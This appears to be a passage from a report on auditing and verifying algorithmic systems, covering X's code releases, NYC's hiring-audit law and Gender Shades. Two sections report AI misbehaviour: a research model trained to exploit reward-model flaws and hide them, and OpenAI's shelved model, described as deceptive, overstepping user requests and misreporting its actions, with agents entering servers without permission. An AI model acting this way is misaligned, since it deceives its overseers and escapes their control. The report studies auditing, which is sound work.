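The reason for ending the project is also unclear. Rotterdam told Braun and colleagues that it had suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove, and that it had already changed the choice of inputs four times. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the city said it had never run code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The news story on the investigation, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, instead links the pause to government-backed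 outside auditors, who had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data risked biased results. These statements could all be true if the internal assessments used some other method or came late. Dated test results and a record of each change to the inputs would settle the question.

### What X published, and what it runs

Rotterdam's model was no longer in use when the journalists examined it. Checking a system that is still running is harder. One example is the social network X, formerly Twitter, which has several times since 2023 published parts of the code that chooses posts for users' "For You" feeds.

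Twitter first released its algorithm's code in March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. The release showed how the system gathered possible posts and which reactions counted most. For example, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75. But Fortune (2023) noted that the machine learning models at the centre of the system were undefined. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted and incomplete, though he saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. He said in CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater* that people would also need the model's inputs, parameters and data to understand the algorithm.

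Even the parts that people could read were easy to misinterpret. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns that this does not mean two to four times as many readers. A higher score moves a post up the feed, users react to it there, and their reactions change later scores. Measuring the boost's effect would require an experiment comparing feeds with and without it, which only Twitter could run.

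The 2023 code also labelled posts according to whether the author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter soon deleted the labels, which it said it had used only to collect statistics. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann treats them as evidence of a preference for Musk's posts. The labels fit either explanation, and readers could not check whether they influenced the ranking model because the company had withheld it.

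*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the regular updates Musk had promised never came. In January 2026 X published the code for a new system, and *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land) reports that Musk promised monthly releases with notes for developers. The new system used a model based on Grok, a large language model, to predict how each user would react to each post, and it had none of the old system's hand-written features.

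In some ways this release revealed less than the one in 2023. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X withheld the importance it gives each reaction "for security reasons", along with the training data and the trained model. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks for his research, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, worried that people would wrongly think they could audit X with these files.

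Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* (2026) records another release on May 15. The largest so far came on August 13 and made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot, which drew on TechCrunch. It included the filters that hide posts, the code that trains the ranking model, and the multiplier X applies to the predicted probability of each reaction. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists these multipliers. The table below uses X's multipliers with invented probabilities for one user and one post.

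| Predicted reaction | Multiplier | Probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 | 10% | +0.0500 |
| Replies | 5 | 1% | +0.0500 |
| Copies the link to share it | 20 | 0.1% | +0.0200 |
| Chooses "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| Reports the post | −234 | 0.005% | −0.0117 |
| Total | | | +0.0867 |

If the user doesn't follow the author, X multiplies the total by 0.75, which gives about 0.065.

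X's scoring formula applies the multiplier for each reaction to the probability that a particular user will react in that way, not to the number of people who have done so. Many readers looked only at the multipliers, 234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation the next day. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less probable than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a very large multiplier. The formula was already in the code, but many people needed the reason for the number before they understood it.

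The release still had gaps. X supplied invented data and smaller versions of the model for experiments, but these cannot recreate a real user's feed. One published label, reserved for emergencies, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. The code shows what the label does, but a reader also needs to know what X regards as an emergency and who makes that decision.

The release also doesn't prove that X runs the code it published. A company could publish an accurate copy and change its servers the next day, leave out a component that adjusts the scores afterwards, or run several versions at once. Antipov notes that some of the settings for promoting new authors depend on which experimental group a user is in. In July 2026, Musk promised that X would invite outside reviewers to examine the running system and confirm that it matched the published code. Pensler reports in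 *Auf GitHub* that unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, but they could have read it without comparing it with what runs on X's servers.

X has also started letting some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the visibility of their posts. Users can compare this summary with the published rules to find mistakes, but X produces both, so a match is only modest evidence.

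### Proving which version is running

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, helped with X's August code release at the invitation of its publisher, SpaceXAI. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) notes that releasing a model's parameters would not by itself establish which system they came from. AI developers' system cards have the same problem, since a company could call two different models "Model 4.5" on consecutive days and no outsider can confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

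Hashes solve part of this problem. If X published the hash of the program on its servers, outsiders would know whether the program had changed from one day to the next. They still wouldn't know whether it came from the published code, because the servers run a compiled program rather than the code itself. Two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files, for example because the compiler inserts the date, and even a slight difference produces a completely different hash.

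A reproducible build removes these differences. The developer fixes the compiler version, the libraries, the dates and everything else that could affect the result, so that anyone who compiles the same code gets exactly the same file. A check would then work as follows:

1. X publishes its source code, its build instructions and the hash of the program on its servers.
2. A reviewer follows the instructions and computes the hash of the resulting program.
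3. If the hashes match, the published code produces the program that X says it is running.
4. Someone still has to confirm that the servers run the program with that hash.

Tang describes reproducible builds as the norm for proprietary operating systems. This seems too generous, because outsiders can't rebuild a program without its source code. The practice is better established in open-source systems such as Debian. But the comparison is helpful, since AI developers rarely give customers even a hash.

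For AI models, Tang proposes three steps. First, the developer would add a hash to the name of every version it deploys and run the model so that it always gives the same output for the same input. Customers who had saved a question and its answer could then have someone replay it later. Second, the developer would run the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, and keep complete transcripts that nobody could alter. Third, it would deposit an identical copy of the model with a third party, which would release it on terms agreed in advance, such as once public models had overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. After the release, anybody could check the hash and repeat the tests.

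Engineers have already tried something like the second step. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI wanted to keep its test questions secret from Google, and Google wanted to keep the model's parameters secret from AVERI. After both approved the code that would run the test, they sent the encrypted questions and parameters into a sealed environment on Google's computers. The hardware supplied evidence, called attestation, that it was running the approved code. The fourth step of the check on X would also require attestation. Google couldn't have prepared the model for the questions because it couldn't see them in advance.

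Provided that the hardware was secure, the test established which code ran on that occasion, but not that Google's customers use the same model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page on methods for verifying AI, mentions a possible solution, a prototype that Anthropic has committed to developing. It would sign each of a model's outputs to prove which set of parameters produced it.

A hash also covers only the files included in it, which for a chatbot may leave out its instructions and tools. X's feed is even harder to reproduce because it depends on new posts and on each user's recent activity, so a reviewer replaying one person's feed would need a copy of all that data from the same moment. A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, so Rotterdam could have published its model's hash every year without revealing that the model penalised people who had not passed a Dutch test.

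### What more access adds

The journalists needed to run the model to learn that. They could have found most of the disparities with black-box access and realistic data, because the two-copies test requires only inputs and scores. They could not have found the unused bias script without the code, or the shortage of young people without the training data.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and they give further reasons for wanting access to a model's parameters. With the parameters, an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures directly instead of guessing which questions will expose them. The auditor can also look for signs of what the model is computing internally, or train it a little further to see whether a behaviour the developer suppressed comes back. Diakopoulos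 gives the example of a chatbot audit in which access to the parameters lets the auditor check whether further training would remove the chatbot's safeguards. This is a realistic danger if the parameters are public or customers can train the chatbot themselves, and ordinary questions would not reveal it.

Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or through software that runs their calculations without letting them copy the parameters. Such arrangements reduce the risk but give the developer more control over the audit.

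In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an experiment that bears on the value of access. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and to avoid admitting it. The model also began to exploit flaws left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than memorised a list of habits.

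Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them could examine its parameters and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data for suspicious documents, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks up a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret.

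The result fits the argument for greater access, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. That team may also have been less skilled or have chosen a poor strategy early on. And because the other three teams had both the parameters and the data, the comparison can't show which was more useful.

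Some methods fall between these levels of access. In later tests, Marks and colleagues got the model to reveal information about the flaws by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal them was less effective. This doesn't require the parameters, but most chat products don't allow it. A developer could let auditors do this with little risk to its trade secrets.

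The search was easier than it might be in practice because the training data contained documents that described the flaws in plain language. A team could find these documents by searching for the right words. The nearest equivalent in Rotterdam's data was a column that recorded many people's language as 0, and the city could not explain what the 0 meant.

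## Judging whether audits and documentation change outcomes

An auditor can confirm every record, or expose a hidden flaw, without changing anything for the people a system affects. Those people benefit only if somebody notices a problem, reports it to people who can act and gets it fixed, and fewer people are harmed as a result. Most studies of audits and documentation measure only one of these steps.

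### A chain of effects

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose the invented city's systems contain 100 serious problems. Auditors notice 60% of them and report 80% of what they notice. The city fixes half of the reported problems, and 70% of the fixes work. Only about 17 of the 100 problems then stop harming people:

100 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 16.8

Auditors who noticed 90% of the problems would raise this number to about 25. If the city acted on every report, it would rise to about 34 even with the original auditors.

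To show that an audit caused an action rather than just preceded it, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without the audit.

| Step | Sign that it happened | Comparison that would show the audit caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the problem | A reviewer names it | Reviewers who receive the audit or document, and others who don't, chosen at random |
| Somebody reports it | The finding reaches the public or a person who can act | Organisations that have to publish, and similar ones that don't |
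| The developer fixes it | The developer changes or withdraws the system | Systems audited this year, and similar ones that are due for an audit next year |
| Fewer people suffer harm | For example, fewer needless home visits | The number of people harmed in both groups, including by whatever replaced the system |

Boyd's experiment with datasheets belongs in the first row. Liang and colleagues' experiment with model cards measured downloads, which don't fit any row.

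A city with 40 systems and enough auditors for 20 a year could choose at random which 20 to audit first, then compare the two groups at the end of the year. The comparison could understate the benefit of audits, because teams still waiting for one may fix problems before the auditors arrive.

### New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated employment decision tools, software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. These employers must get the tool independently audited every year, post the results online, and tell applicants that they use it. The audit checks for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, alone and in combination, but not by age or disability.

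The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

If a tool selects 120 of 400 women (30%) and 160 of 400 men (40%), the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. This tool would need to select eight more women, 128 in total, to reach 0.8. When a tool produces scores instead of yes-or-no answers, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

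A tool can have a high ratio and still reject one group far more often than another. One that passes 98% of men and 85% of women has a ratio of 0.87, yet it rejects women seven and a half times as often as men. Employers may also use several tools in a row. If each of three tools has a ratio of 0.85, women's overall ratio could be as low as 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. The ratio also doesn't show whether the rejected women could have done the job.

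The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can post a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless other discrimination laws prevent it. According to *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with people involved in these audits, the theory behind the law was that informed applicants and the risk to companies' reputations would push employers and software vendors towards fairer tools. This is a lot to expect of applicants, since employers don't have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires one (*Null Compliance*, 2024), and applicants have no figures on how biased the human reviewers are.

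### Why missing audits don't prove a breach

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other 95% may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software but weigh its scores differently, so that only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

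An employer with no visible audit might therefore not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It might have put the audit on a page that nobody found, or kept the audit private because it disliked the result, which would be a breach. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. Researchers could count the employers that visibly complied, but they could not calculate what share of covered employers had not complied.

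Nearly all the audits that employers did publish reported ratios above 0.8. This may depend more on which employers publish than on how the hiring software performs. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 of them get ratios above 0.8 for every group. If 16 of those 60 publish their results but only 1 of the other 40 does, 94% of the published audits will report ratios above 0.8 for every group, although 40% of all the audits found a low ratio.

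Employers have a financial reason not to publish poor ratios. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published poor ratio could give someone the evidence to bring one. But the published results could also be good because vendors know about the 0.8 rule and try to meet it.

Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every audit report they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. This larger collection still has a selection problem, because it includes only what employers chose to post. To measure the law's effect on discrimination, researchers would need selection rates from all the employers it covers, from before and after July 2023, and from similar employers elsewhere. The city could start by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses such software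 and, if it claims an exemption, why. It could also require employers to file every audit with the regulator, since they currently only have to post audits on their own websites.

### What auditors and the State Comptroller found

*Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023, helps explain why the audits reveal so little. Auditors had great difficulty getting data. Software vendors often hold the data and the model, but the law places its duties on employers, partly because the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. People in the field also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The study distinguishes four kinds of auditor, who offer different services, and concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. According to the study, industry lobbying had also narrowed the definition of a covered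 tool until most companies considered theirs exempt.

Sixteen interviews are good evidence of how audits go wrong, but not of how often they do. Some auditors who had published reports declined to take part, and some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had commented on the city's draft rules, so they already had views about the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. New York's State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published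 audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

The staff called these potential breaches, so some may turn out to be lawful. The difference between 1 and 17 still suggests that the department failed at the first step of the chain, even though the evidence was already public. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DLA Piper writes that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Repeating the Comptroller's review would be an easy way to check whether these changes help the department find more problems.

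### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool. But the employer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one.

The best evidence on whether auditors' incentives matter comes from pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technicians to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year,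 these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they were reporting honestly. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants they audited also reduced emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

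Because the researchers assigned the new rules at random, it is hard to attribute the improvement to anything else. The trial measured emissions but not effects on people's health. It can't show which rule mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together.

Audits of US federal grants provide weaker evidence. Organisations that spend large amounts of grant money usually choose their own auditors. In 2007, federal inspectors general published the *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project*. From a random sample of 208 audits, they estimated that about 49% of all such audits were acceptable, 16% had limited reliability and 35% were unacceptable. The auditors' files often contained no evidence of required tests. The review did not compare auditors chosen by the recipients with auditors assigned by the government, so low fees or poor training could also explain the faults.

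Competition among auditors may make them more lenient. In New York State, drivers choose which garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

The incentives in these cases closely resemble those of AI auditors who depend on their clients for repeat business. But bias is harder to measure than smoke, because two honest AI auditors may choose different data, groups and ways to count errors, while two honest technicians testing the same chimney should get similar readings. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for exceeding a limit, whereas New York's law sets no limit on bias, so a truthful audit might change nothing.

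A city could still use parts of the trial's design by collecting audit fees in a fund, assigning qualified auditors at random, and giving a second auditor the data from one audit in ten to see whether the ratios match. But random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and practitioners in New York could not agree on who qualified.

### Before and after the Gender Shades audit

Outsiders who audit a product uninvited avoid the problem of payment. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested software that classifies faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the three companies whose software they tested. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not covered. They published the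 results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Company | In the original audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

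All three audited companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. The two unaudited companies had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the audited companies in 2017. This comparison is among the best evidence that public criticism can lead developers to fix an AI product.

Other explanations are possible. Face analysis was improving quickly, so the audited companies might have reduced their errors anyway. The results for Amazon and Kairos count against this only partly, because nobody had tested them on these photographs in 2017, so they might have improved from an even worse starting point or always lagged behind. The audited companies might also have improved mainly on this type of photograph, a well-lit portrait of a politician, after learning how the researchers would test them. They may also have planned some of the updates before the audit,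 though the audit could still have changed the updates' timing or priority.

A stronger study would have tested all five companies at the start, published the results for a random subset, and later retested all five on new photographs.

The follow-up measured whether the software had become more accurate, but not whether it did less harm. Software that classifies faces more accurately can still hurt people, for example if the police use it to monitor a protest. Microsoft later decided that the feature itself was a problem and announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature.

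### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies public pressure to documentation instead of products. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build, according to how much they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Several things changed between editions:

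| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13, including Chinese companies for the first time |
| Questions | 100 indicators | The same 100 | Substantially revised |
| Source of information | The researchers searched public documents | Companies submitted reports | Companies submitted reports, except for six that the researchers investigated themselves |

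The rise in scores in 2024 is reasonably good evidence that scoring companies led them to disclose more. The questions had not changed, and every company scored in both years published something new. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Many prepared their reports because the index requested them, and several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Part of the rise is less impressive because several companies earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data, which is useful information but easy to provide.

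The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. New companies with low scores, such as xAI with 14, pulled the average down, but scores also fell at companies the index had covered before. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. If the new questions were harder, a company's score could fall without any change in its behaviour. But all six companies faced the same questions, so harder questions alone don't explain why Mistral lost so much more than Amazon. Mistral didn't submit a report in 2025, which may have lowered its score, but Anthropic didn't submit one either and lost only 5 points.

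Wan and colleagues could separate these causes by also scoring the 2025 documents on the old questions. For now, the clearest evidence of a decline is that companies stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it ranked in the top three that year.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a developer can disclose almost everything on the list if it wants to. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Public scoring may therefore do more to raise low scores than to encourage excellent ones, although xAI and Midjourney still scored only 14.

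The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures reporting, and nobody has shown that companies with higher scores fix more problems or harm fewer people. It could still help indirectly, since its developers say the 2023 edition influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models, which will apply even to companies that don't care about their scores.

### Two decisions to stop

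Organisations sometimes withdraw a system because of what their own tests found. Amsterdam, for example, stopped using Smart Check to choose welfare applications for investigation after its 2023 pilot. The city had designed the model unusually carefully, and its tests had both good and bad effects on the decision.

After tests on old investigations showed bias, the team reweighted the training cases, and repeating the tests indicated that this had largely worked. That result was misleading because the old cases did not resemble the city's daily intake. Only the pilot revealed that the bias had reversed. Without it, the city could have launched the model with documents that described it as fairer than caseworkers.

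The pilot very probably led the city to stop the project. The decision came soon afterwards, the responsible official cited the bias, and the city had worked on the project for years and wanted it to succeed. The data protection officer and outside consultants had given approvals that let the project continue. To test whether the model caused needless investigations, the pilot exposed real applicants to them. The Participation Council had told the city to stop in 2022, and following its advice would have spared applicants the pilot's mistakes.

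It is less clear how many people benefited from the decision. The model had flagged more applicants than the old process, so stopping it probably prevented some needless investigations. But the work went back to caseworkers, who had their own biases. A full assessment would count needless investigations both during the pilot and in the years after it.

OpenAI made a similar decision about a much more capable system. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026)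 reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that it also failed to tell people about things it had or hadn't done.

These tests could affect a launch because OpenAI had connected them to decisions. In an account of the model's development, OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment thresholds after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's safety overview for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. That matters because a model withheld from customers can still do harm when the company uses it internally.

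Outside pressure may also have contributed to the decision. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The company may have based its decision on the tests but applied them more strictly because of the incidents.

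Three documents would help separate these causes: the limit OpenAI wrote down before the tests, the model's scores, and the scores of earlier released models. If GPT-6 Astra would also have failed, OpenAI's standard had changed more than its models had. Jain's explanation suggests that the decision involved judgement as well as a pass mark. Kobie quotes her describing a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Comparing the shelved model with OpenAI's next release, on the same tests and with the same limits, would show whether the company had fixed the behaviour or relaxed its standard.

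Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Amsterdam's officials at least had to explain themselves to an elected council. A company that finds the same problem in testing, but is under greater commercial pressure, could decide differently, and outsiders might never learn about it.

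### Whether audits can do harm

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to trust a system they would otherwise have questioned. In January 2021, the hiring-software company HireVue announced the results of an outside audit and said its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that the auditor had examined only one use. The audit had not covered the features that critics worried about most, such as the analysis of applicants' faces. The audit may have been sound, but an employer who read only the announcement could have thought it covered the whole product.

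A simple calculation shows when false assurance outweighs the benefits. Suppose 100 employers each use a different hiring tool to assess 1,000 people a year, and 20 of the tools are seriously biased. Biased tools then assess 20,000 people. Audits find half of the biased tools, and the employers drop them. If the other employers feel reassured and start using their tools on twice as many people, the 10 remaining biased tools still assess 20,000 people, so the audits have achieved nothing. More generally, audits reduce the number of people exposed only if:

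growth in use < 1 ÷ (1 − share of biased tools that audits remove)

If audits remove 80% of the biased tools, use would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit, but if they remove none, any growth in use does harm. Local Law 144, as written, is close to removing none, because employers don't have to drop a tool that does badly in an audit.

Defenders of audits can reply that employers also buy unaudited software, often relying on a vendor's promises, so they would seldom be suitably cautious without a weak audit. Defenders can also cite Gujarat, where the usual audits gave the regulator false assurance about most of the worst-polluting plants. When researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, the audits became far more truthful and the plants polluted less. This result is a good argument for reforming audits, but a poor defence of audits that keep the old arrangements.

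Nobody knows how much a typical AI audit reassures people, but an experiment could measure it. Researchers could give recruiters a biased hiring tool and a set of applications. One group would receive no audit, a second would receive a summary like those employers post in New York, and a third would receive the same summary with a plain statement of what the auditor had not tested. If the second group corrected fewer of the tool's mistakes than the first, that would show that an audit summary can do harm through false assurance. The third group would show whether stating the audit's limits prevents that harm.
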